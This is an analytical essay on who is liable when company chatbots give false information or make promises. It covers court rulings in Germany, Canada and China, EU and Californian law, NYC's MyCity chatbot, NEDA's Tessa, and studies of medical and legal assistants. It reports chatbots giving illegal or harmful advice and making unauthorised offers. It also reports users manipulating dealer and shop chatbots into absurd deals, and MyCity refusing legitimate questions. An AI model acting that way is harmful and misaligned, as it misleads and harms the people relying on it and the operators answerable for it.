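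The judges then considered what would follow if it did apply, and Aesthetify still lost. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is qualified, especially after years of news reports about botched procedures. The company knew this, since it had advertised its other doctors' specialist titles, which it admitted only eight days before the hearing. The law also requires particular care from health care businesses. In the court's view, a conscientious operator would have expected customers to ask about doctors' qualifications and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Because the later repair had been so easy, it was reasonable to expect the company to make it before launch.

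This second line of reasoning is probably more useful to operators than the first because it does not require them to predict everything a chatbot could get wrong. They have to identify the likely questions that matter to customers' decisions and make sure the chatbot answers those correctly. For the airline in the earlier example, those questions would surely include one about refunds after an illness.

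Finally, the company argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, so customers would check the chatbot's answers, and that the doctors' profiles on the website were correct. The court found no basis for assuming that people are generally so cautious. It thought that many people particularly trust a computer's answer because they consider machines less prone to error than humans. It added that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed one.

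That last remark is hard to rebut. The claim about public trust is more doubtful, since the court cited no research for it and people may become more wary as they encounter chatbots' mistakes. A later court might reach a different view if it had good evidence that customers routinely check what chatbots tell them.

The judges left open whether an operator is also liable for a false statement that a user provokes with a loaded question. They did not have to decide this because they described the three questions to the chatbot as neither loaded nor suggestive. The threshold for a loaded question cannot be very low, because the first question already contained the exact title that the chatbot then confirmed. But many customers ask questions that more strongly suggest the answer they hope for, such as "I can still claim this after my flight, can't I?" Because they are not trying to trick anyone,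 a court could reasonably treat them differently from a person seeking a false answer to use in a lawsuit.

The judgment is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the court granted leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because responsibility for a chatbot's false information raises new legal questions. No ruling by the higher court was known as of early December 2026. That court could uphold the result but still reject the repair as evidence of control, or limit liability for answers that no reasonable operator could have expected.

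### Google's AI Overviews

Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, the Munich Regional Court also dealt with false statements about outsiders. LG München I (2026) concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. Some of these had linked two related publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps, citing a law firm's article that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

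The court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers sought. It held that Google was responsible for the summaries as its own statements, because they organised and evaluated the search results in new words and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the summaries by following the links, but the court replied that a speaker is not excused merely because further research could prove the statement false. The court added that Google could itself compare each summary with its source pages, as an answer check does.

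The judges considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint. They did not have to settle this because the publishers had complained and Google had still not made the comparison. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that a court in Aachen issued an interim order against Google in October 2026 over false statements in its AI Mode about a senior hospital doctor.

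### California removes one defence

As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American court decision in a case like *Moffatt* or the Hamm case. California has already ruled out one likely defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

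AB 316 is narrow because it gives customers no new right to compensation. A Californian passenger given a false answer about a refund would still need an ordinary legal claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, and would have to prove each part of it. The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also preserves other defences. The operator can present evidence that the chatbot's answer did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that another party shares the fault.

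California therefore rules out the autonomy argument but still allows the foreseeability argument. For example, an operator could show that it had tested the chatbot on several hundred refund questions and that the false answer arose from an unusual combination of facts. A California court may consider this evidence under AB 316, but in Hamm it would not have prevented the injunction under the court's main line of reasoning.

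### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules that make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The new definition of a product includes software, and therefore AI systems, even when the customer uses them over the internet.

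The directive's strict liability covers only three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither Moffatt nor the woman who missed her chance of a voucher could claim under it. They would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place for such claims.

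The rules therefore do not cover a shop's chatbot that sends a customer a false returns deadline. They could cover a photo service's chatbot that mistakenly deletes a family's pictures, if the family cannot recover them for free.

False medical information is a difficult case. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer falls seriously ill. The directive covers this kind of injury. But the European Union states in the preamble that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot only supplied information.

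The customer could reply that a chatbot's answer, unlike the fixed contents of an e-book, is produced by running software. The same preamble states that software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The customer's argument seems better, because the exclusion is about stored content. But the text does not mention generated answers, so the courts will have to decide.

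If such claims succeed, operators may be liable as well as AI developers. The directive counts a company as a manufacturer if it has a product made for it or puts its own name or trademark on one. A pharmacy that presents a supplier's chatbot as its own could well count as one. The maker of a defective component, which might include the developer of the language model, can also be liable. An injured customer can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the others.

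The directive also makes it harder for a defendant to win by withholding evidence. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

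A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use. A label such as "AI can make mistakes" has limited legal value, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. A company can escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. It would struggle to argue this about hallucination in general, because researchers have documented it at length.

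European politicians are still arguing about the remaining gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the MEP Brando Benifei discuss the withdrawal of a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules. A Green MEP compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Product liability already covers damage to a house, but it does not cover the harm from a false refund rule.

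### The case against near-strict liability

DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment may be signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say, however careful the companies have been. This is roughly true of injunctions under German unfair competition law. But the fine that the Hamm court threatened requires a culpable breach, and *Moffatt* was formally a negligence case. Neither operator presented good evidence of careful testing, so it is too early to conclude that such evidence would make no difference to a claim for compensation.

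Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a German law firm's comment on the Hamm ruling, makes the main objection to a strict rule. Operators cannot foresee every response when they set up an assistant, and they will often learn of an infringement only from the false answer, so the risk is unpredictable. A company can proofread a web page once, but it can only sample a chatbot's possible answers, so a rule that treats the two alike demands far more from the company with the chatbot.

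Strict liability could also hurt customers. An operator that has to pay for every false answer but earns nothing from correct ones may switch the assistant off, or have it answer difficult questions with a link to the terms and conditions. Customers who would have received a correct answer at midnight would then have to wait for the phone lines to open.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the errors cost. In the earlier illustration, 95 of 9,500 valid questions received false answers. If one in ten of those false answers led to a successful claim as large as Moffatt's damages, the operator would pay about C$6,200, or 65 cents per valid question. Most companies could afford that, and it may well be less than they save by not having staff answer the questions. The cost would be much higher if a single answer led to a serious injury or a fine of €250,000. Near-strict liability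 therefore seems unlikely to make airlines withdraw their refund assistants, but it might discourage cautious companies from offering useful health information.

If a careful operator did not have to pay for its chatbot's false statement, the customer would often bear the cost of an error that she could neither prevent nor detect, while the operator kept the savings from the chatbot. The operator wrote the refund rules, chose the chatbot, can correct it and can spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers. These reasons are strongest for statements about the operator's own rules, because it has the correct answer in its files and can usually put things right by honouring what the chatbot said. They are weaker when the question was loaded or so unusual that no sensible test would have included it.

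DLA Piper recommends testing, monitoring and auditing customer-facing chatbots, especially in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Records of that work would give an operator evidence of reasonable care, which Air Canada never offered. They could also help the operator contest a German fine or argue in California that the error was unforeseeable, but they would not have prevented the injunction against Aesthetify.

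## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

Moffatt recovered money because Air Canada's chatbot had misdescribed the airline's rules. A chatbot can also make a promise, such as to sell a used car at a certain price, and the customer may want the company to keep it. That claim falls under contract law, which has different conditions and can lead to a very different sum.

### False statements and promises

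"You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days" is a statement about a company's rules. If it is false, a customer can claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. Damages are meant to undo the effect of relying on the false statement.

"We will pay you C$27,000 for your car" is a promise. Once it is part of a contract, the company must keep it or pay damages, no matter how careful the company was. Damages aim to put the customer in the position she would have been in if the company had kept its promise.

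A promise becomes a contract in Ontario only if there is an offer, acceptance, consideration and a meeting of the minds, according to *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Toronto law firm TC Walker Lawyers. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side can make a contract just by agreeing. Acceptance means agreeing to those same terms. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in return. Courts generally judge whether there was a meeting of the minds by what the parties' words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, so a company's private intentions matter little.

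Some chatbot promises aren't binding because the customer gives nothing in return, which lawyers call a lack of consideration. If a hotel's assistant simply offers a free night to a guest who has complained, the offer is legally a gift, and the hotel can usually take it back. The offer is more likely to bind the hotel if the guest agrees to drop the complaint in exchange. A dealer's offer to buy a car doesn't have this problem, because the dealer gets a car for its money.

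### The BMW dealer's offer

In June 2026 CBC News reported on a dispute between BMW Toronto and a customer, Zack Giacomelli, who had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership in 2023. The car was back at the dealership for an expensive repair when he asked online whether the dealer would buy it.

He soon received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on the CBC report. Quinn confirmed the balance on his car loan and offered exactly that amount, C$27,162.79. The deal would leave him with "no money owing, and no cash back", according to texts quoted in The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*.

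Giacomelli was happy with the price but asked for more to see what would happen. Jalopnik puts his counter-offer at C$28,500 and The Autopian at C$28,000, although both rely on CBC. Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and "the team" would consider it, then added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. He said Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the dealer would pay only C$20,000. Giacomelli had thought he was texting an employee. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI.

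The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that the dealer had set Quinn up only to relay employees' offers. After an employee's miscommunication, Quinn had mistaken the loan balance for the dealer's price. The dealer reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted immediately.

Jalopnik and The Autopian both suggest that Canadian law was on Giacomelli's side, citing the Air Canada case. But Moffatt had bought two tickets before learning that the chatbot was wrong, whereas the dealer corrected Quinn's mistake within minutes. Giacomelli had lost almost nothing by relying on that mistake, so a claim for misrepresentation would have been worth very little. If the car was worth C$20,000, a claim for breach of contract would have been worth C$7,162.79, but he could win it only if he had a contract with the dealer.

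### Did the two sides agree?

Quinn's first text looks like an offer because it identified the car and named an exact price. TC Walker Lawyers report that a human sales consultant sent a written quote valid until 29 May 2026, details that the press accounts lack.

A company can normally withdraw an offer by telling the other side before they accept. The expiry date probably would not have prevented a withdrawal, because at common law a promise to keep an offer open is binding only if the other side has given something for it. TC Walker Lawyers think a customer could still argue that the date created an expectation.

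The Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* concludes that Giacomelli had no enforceable contract because he made a counter-offer instead of accepting the C$27,162.79 offer. A counter-offer rejects the original offer and proposes new terms. On this view, the original offer had lapsed before the dealer phoned, and the call removed any doubt.

He might reply that he was only asking whether the dealer could go higher. Courts distinguish such an inquiry from a counter-offer, and an inquiry leaves the original offer open. But this argument would not be enough to win, because the dealer withdrew the offer before he accepted it.

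His better argument is that his counter-offer was itself an offer, and that Quinn accepted it. According to Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, a lawyer whom CBC consulted similarly thought it reasonable to believe that the two sides had an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". If she is right, the dealer owed Giacomelli the higher price, and he settled for about C$1,000 less.

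The reference to "the team" weakens this argument. An acceptance has to be final, and Quinn had just told him that other people would consider the price. It is also unclear which price the two sides were going to lock in. The lawyer's own firm, TC Walker Lawyers, is more cautious in its article and accepts that a court might find no contract.

The dealers' association is therefore probably right about the result, but its main argument would have failed if Giacomelli had answered the first text with "I accept".

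The dealer's other arguments are weaker. It says that Quinn was not registered with OMVIC, Ontario's regulator of car dealers, as a human salesperson must be, and that nobody had signed a written contract. TC Walker Lawyers note that Ontario generally requires writing only for certain kinds of contract, such as some land deals and guarantees. The province's Electronic Commerce Act also expressly allows contracts made through "electronic agents", software that acts for a party. Special rules for car dealers may still matter, but it would be odd if a dealer could escape a deal because its own salesperson was unregistered.

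### Could Quinn speak for the dealer?

If Giacomelli had accepted the first offer at once, the dealer could have argued that Quinn had no authority to set a price. An agent has actual authority when the company, its principal, has given the agent permission to act. Quinn had permission to relay employees' offers, but not to make its own.

A company may still be bound by its chatbot's promise under the doctrine of apparent authority. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that the doctrine applies when someone has no permission to act for a company, but others reasonably believe they do because of what the company did or failed to do. A chatbot cannot formally be an agent because it is not a legal person, but the law firm considers the doctrine a natural fit.

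The belief has to come from the company's conduct. Neither a human agent nor a chatbot can create authority just by telling a customer "I'm allowed to approve this". But BMW Toronto had given its chatbot a human name, Quinn, and let it text customers about selling their cars. It also used Quinn to deliver genuine offers, and a customer had no way to tell a genuine offer from a mistaken one. That makes a strong case that Quinn had apparent authority to communicate the first price.

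The case that Quinn could accept a higher price is much weaker. Its mention of "the team" suggested that somebody else would decide.

In the law journal post *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that companies should generally answer for their chatbots' promises, partly because customers cannot know which promises the company has approved. She would also give little weight to standard disclaimers. This is persuasive for a vague warning that AI can make mistakes, since a customer cannot learn from it who can approve a deal. It is less persuasive for a clear notice that only a manager can agree a price, because a customer who has read that notice can hardly believe the chatbot has the authority.

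Courts may not need agency law if they treat the chatbot as a tool, as the Hamm court did. The chatbot's text is then the dealer's own message, so the dealer would have made the offer itself. Its remaining defence would be that the offer was a mistake.

### A customer who knows better

A company usually cannot escape a contract because of a mistake the customer had no reason to notice. But common-law courts will generally not enforce the contract if the customer knew, or should have realised, that the company did not mean what its offer said.

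In its defence, BMW Toronto could have pointed out that Quinn's price matched the loan balance to the cent and was 36% above the dealer's own valuation, for a car that needed major work. That defence would probably have failed, because paying off a customer's loan in exchange for the car is an understandable deal and Giacomelli had not seen the dealer's valuation.

In 2023, a user tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The dealership could easily have defeated a claim to enforce that promise. The low price alone does not rule out a contract, because courts do not normally ask whether consideration is adequate, and the conversation had the outward form of an agreement. But the user knew that no dealer sells such a car for a dollar, so he also knew that the reply did not reflect what this dealer was willing to do. That knowledge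 also rules out apparent authority, because he cannot have believed that the dealer had authorized its chatbot to sell cars at that price.

A less extreme case appeared on a British legal advice forum in February 2026. As Hinojosa retells the post, a customer of a small business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

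The post is one side's anonymous account, but the facts as described favour the business. The customer had watched the chatbot give way over an hour of haggling, and the ordering system then rejected the discount. This weakens the customer's case, even though haggling is not dishonest and an 80% discount is possible. A customer who politely asks for 10% off and gets a working code would be in a far better position, even if the business had never approved the discount.

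### Laws written for automated contracts

American law has recognised contracts made by software for more than two decades. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Act contains three rules.

Two of the three rules on contracts made by software appear in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000). The first allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The second allows an electronic agent and a person to form one, for example when the person freely does something that she knows, or has reason to know, will make the software complete the transaction. Clicking a "Buy" button clearly qualifies, and so would typing "yes" to a chatbot that can place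 orders. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114* gives Colorado's version of the third rule, which leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

Section 14 prevents a dealer from arguing that no contract can exist because no human saw the conversation. It doesn't establish that the chatbot's words were an offer, or that the customer accepted it or overlooked an obvious mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. According to the guide published with the text, the model law can apply to consumer transactions, subject to consumer protection law (UNCITRAL, 2025).

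Under Article 5, which resembles the American rule, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 determines whose action it was, using any procedure the parties have agreed on for deciding this. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In Quinn's case, all three point to the dealer. Article 7 does not decide the action's legal effect, so the dealer could still argue that the customer never accepted.

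Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with surprising outputs. It prevents a customer from relying on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The customer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

BMW Toronto would fail the second condition, since Giacomelli had no reason to suspect a mistake. It might also fail the first, because a chatbot that handles both loan balances and prices can foreseeably confuse them.

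The one-dollar Tahoe clearly meets the second condition. The first is less certain than it looks, because car dealers now have good reason to expect people to try to trick their chatbots, and a user could argue that the dealer should have foreseen this attempt. The dealer's best answer is that the first condition depends on whether it could have expected this particular sale, not just some attempt at manipulation. Even if that answer failed, the user would still be unlikely to get the car, because article 8 leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

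Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle these matters in advance by agreement, but a customer selling one car will rarely have such an agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses to use. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted the draft.

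### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has also ruled on a chatbot's promise. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose AI assistant about applying to a university, and it described a campus incorrectly. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

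The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Some accounts, including one by lawyer Ivy Liang of Gowling WLG, date the ruling to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025 and cites a court notice, published on 29 December, that the judgment had taken effect.

Under Chinese law, a promise binds a company only if it is the company's declaration of intent, an outward expression of its will to create a legal obligation. The court gave four reasons why this promise was not one:

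1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate such an intention.
3. Social attitudes and business practice gave the user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

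The court also rejected the user's claim that the false information had harmed him by making him spend time checking facts and miss a chance to apply. It found no fault because the company had displayed prominent warnings and used search to improve accuracy. The user had no evidence of an actual loss, and the court found that the error had not influenced his decision about where to apply.

No Canadian court ruled on Quinn's offer; the dealer paid after a call from journalists. The case therefore doesn't show that Canada enforces chatbots' promises while China does not, and comparing the facts of the cases is more useful than comparing the countries.

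| | BMW Toronto's Quinn | The Hangzhou assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | Dealer buying and selling cars | Provider of a general information service |
| What the operator authorised | Relaying employees' offers to buy cars | Answering questions and writing text |
| What the customer could reasonably believe | That an employee was making an ordinary offer | That an AI system, already wrong once, had made an unusual promise |
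| Loss | The difference between two prices | None proven |
| Legal system | Common law | Civil code |

The operator's role and what it had authorised explain most of the difference. If a court applied the four Hangzhou reasons to Quinn, the first would still favour the dealer, but the second would not, because the dealer used Quinn to communicate its offers. The third would favour Giacomelli, since dealers buy cars every day. He would also have a good argument on the fourth, because the dealer presented Quinn as its representative.

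The Hangzhou user's weak grounds for relying on the promise also counted heavily against him. He knew he was using an AI system and had already caught it in an error when it made the promise. Such a company would not normally pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus.

The user's lack of loss helped to defeat the claim about false information, but if the promise had been binding, the company would have owed the money whether or not the user had lost anything.

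The legal systems also differ less than the outcomes suggest. An Ontario court would probably have rejected the 100,000-yuan claim as well, because the user gave nothing in return and could not reasonably have taken the promise seriously. The systems differ most over the first reason, which taken alone would free every company from every promise its chatbot made, including those made in ordinary sales. The UNCITRAL model law is also based on the premise that software has no will of its own, but under it somebody must therefore be using the software, and the output is attributed to that person.

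Ivy Liang concludes from the ruling that AI providers "are not bound by hallucinated promises". That conclusion is too broad if it includes businesses that use an assistant to sell things, and it is uncertain even for general-purpose assistants when the promise is more plausible. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a security guard in China whose AI assistant offered him 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with the assistant's company and proposed a signing date. The company had presumably not authorised the offer, but a person with little experience of AI could have believed it more easily than a promise to pay for a wrong answer.

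After the dispute, BMW Toronto decided that only employees would present buyback offers and that it would make clear to customers when they were dealing with AI. *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, similarly advises dealers to let chatbots book appointments but to require human approval for any binding offer. Both steps reduce a chatbot's apparent authority, especially if the dealer also tells customers who can approve a price. But the dealer has to keep the chatbot's messages consistent with that notice. A customer who has read that a manager must approve every purchase may still think he has a deal if the chatbot then invites him to come in at 3:30 and lock in the price.

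## Wrong medical and legal answers from assistants meant to give them

Wrong medical and legal answers can be harder to put right than a wrong price. BMW Toronto could settle its dispute by honouring the price its chatbot had offered, but a city cannot make an unlawful eviction lawful by honouring its chatbot's answer, and a refund does not make up for a day's delay in going to hospital.

### New York City's business chatbot

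In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. It was part of MyCity, a costly project to put city services on one website.

The Markup's March 2024 investigation *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* found that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. It said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take their workers' tips, and that a restaurant could refuse cash, although the city has banned cash refusals since 2020. When a housing specialist at a legal aid organisation tried it, it wrongly said that there was no limit on the rent a landlord could charge. Ten of The Markup's staff separately asked the voucher question and all got the same false answer, although an earlier attempt had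 produced the right one.

Many of the people at risk had never used the chatbot. For example, if a landlord followed its advice, the tenant would lose the flat, while the landlord might have to pay a penalty. The reporters could not tell whether anyone had acted on the answers.

The city left the chatbot running, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. Its web page soon warned visitors not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. A reporter for The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it said yes. The commissioner for small business had recently told a panel that a case like Air Canada's "can't happen to government".

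Over time the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) shows that this narrowing blocked legitimate questions. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The chatbot left unanswered 23 of the 48 questions from the public that it should have answered, and it was still unreliable on the questions it accepted.

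The city's technology office claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors objected that the office had based this on the prompts it had recorded, and that using all the questions people asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors' most striking figure, that 71% of feedback was negative, is also weak, because it comes from only 70 ratings on more than 2,200 questions. None of these figures distinguishes a clumsy answer about bin collection from one that would lead an employer to break the law.

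Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

### The eating-disorder charity's chatbot

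Researchers built Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, to help prevent eating disorders in people at risk. The original version was much more cautious and could give only replies that people had written in advance. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, said her team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these users.

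A company called Cass operated Tessa, which the charity put on its website in February 2022. That year, Cass added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss tips. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, it also suggested measuring her body fat with calipers, and Maxwell said it gave all this advice after she had mentioned her eating disorder.

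NEDA announced that it had withdrawn Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. A vice-president who had earlier assured journalists that Tessa "can't go off script" at first called Maxwell's account a lie, then apologised. A NEDA statement in Cheddar News' *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* blamed a hack, but the charity's chief executive later said that Cass had changed the chatbot without telling NEDA. The head of Cass replied that the contract provided for the change.

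Whoever is right about the contract, the charity was publicly vouching for a system that no longer existed. Its evidence came from *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), a randomised trial of the version with scripted replies, which can't establish the safety of replies that a model writes later.

NEDA had also received a warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation sent it screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass says this text was part of the script, and the original designers deny writing it. The text was quickly removed, but the operator evidently didn't use the complaint to find out what else Tessa could now tell people.

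### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

MyCity and Tessa gave bad answers, but a user may also end up with the wrong answer when the assistant could give the right one. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study led from Oxford, published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios, such as one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group relied on whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others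 had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios straight to the models, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at identifying a relevant condition. The control group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times as high.

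In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in about a quarter of cases the model never mentioned a condition it could have recognised from the full scenario. In an even larger share, the right condition appeared in the conversation but the participant left it out of the final answer.

The participants only imagined having symptoms, and the experiment ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now long out of date. Newer models should make fewer mistakes of their own, but people may not tell them more or get more out of their replies.

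### The fact the user leaves out

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out some necessary information. The user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Legal questions have the same problem. In New York a landlord cannot lock out a tenant who has lived in a home for 30 days. A landlord who asks "can I change the locks on my tenant?" may not mention how long the person has been there, because nothing in the question suggests that it matters. An assistant that answers without asking has to guess how long the tenant has lived there.

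Doctors and lawyers deal with this by asking questions, and the best evidence that assistants should too comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users describing their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant. One version had a single instruction, to restrict its answers to medical and health topics, and otherwise let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, or at least had to keep the conversation going for several turns.

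The researchers compared the assistant's five most likely diagnoses with what participants later reported hearing from a clinician. The versions that interviewed participants were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that only had to stay on topic. Accuracy was similar whether the questions came from a standard medical list or the model chose its own.

This is also the clearest sign of progress since the Oxford trial. In 517 of the cases, independent clinicians read the same conversations and listed possible diagnoses. The assistant's lists were more likely to include the right one (odds ratio 2.56). The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, since clinicians would normally ask their own questions and examine the patient. Google was testing its own system, and participants reported their own diagnoses. The study also did not measure whether participants made better decisions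 about seeking care, an outcome on which Bean's participants showed no gain.

Models also differ in how much information they ask for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models by having them request clinical facts one at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the worst scored 40.2%. Models that collected more of the available facts tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), although stronger models may be better at both asking and reasoning.

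### Right in general, wrong for this person

Most of what Tessa told Maxwell would look ordinary in a leaflet for adults who want to lose weight, but it was dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Checking it against general medical references would not have caught the error, because the advice was wrong for the person receiving it.

Some of the MyCity answers look similar. No federal law requires shops to take cash, and federal law generally doesn't require private landlords to accept housing vouchers, so both answers would have been right in many parts of the country. They were wrong in New York, which has stricter rules. The model may have given the more common rule, as models do with refund deadlines. That can't explain why the chatbot said employers could keep workers' tips, which is illegal throughout the United States.

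The best-known test of legal assistants, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), found the same kind of error in products made for lawyers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases and base their answers on what they find. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database. Searching a database helped a good deal, but the tools still fell far short of the "hallucination-free" citations that some vendors had advertised.

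One recurring error was relying on a real authority that did not apply, because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or a later decision had overruled it. A lawyer can discover this by checking the citation, but a tenant who sees the name of a real case probably can't. The tests date from 2024 and included deliberately difficult questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how these companies' current products perform.

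A chatbot could easily solve part of the problem by asking where the user lives. In one conversation from Bean's study, the model recommended that a user in Britain call a partial American phone number and also "Triple Zero", Australia's emergency number.

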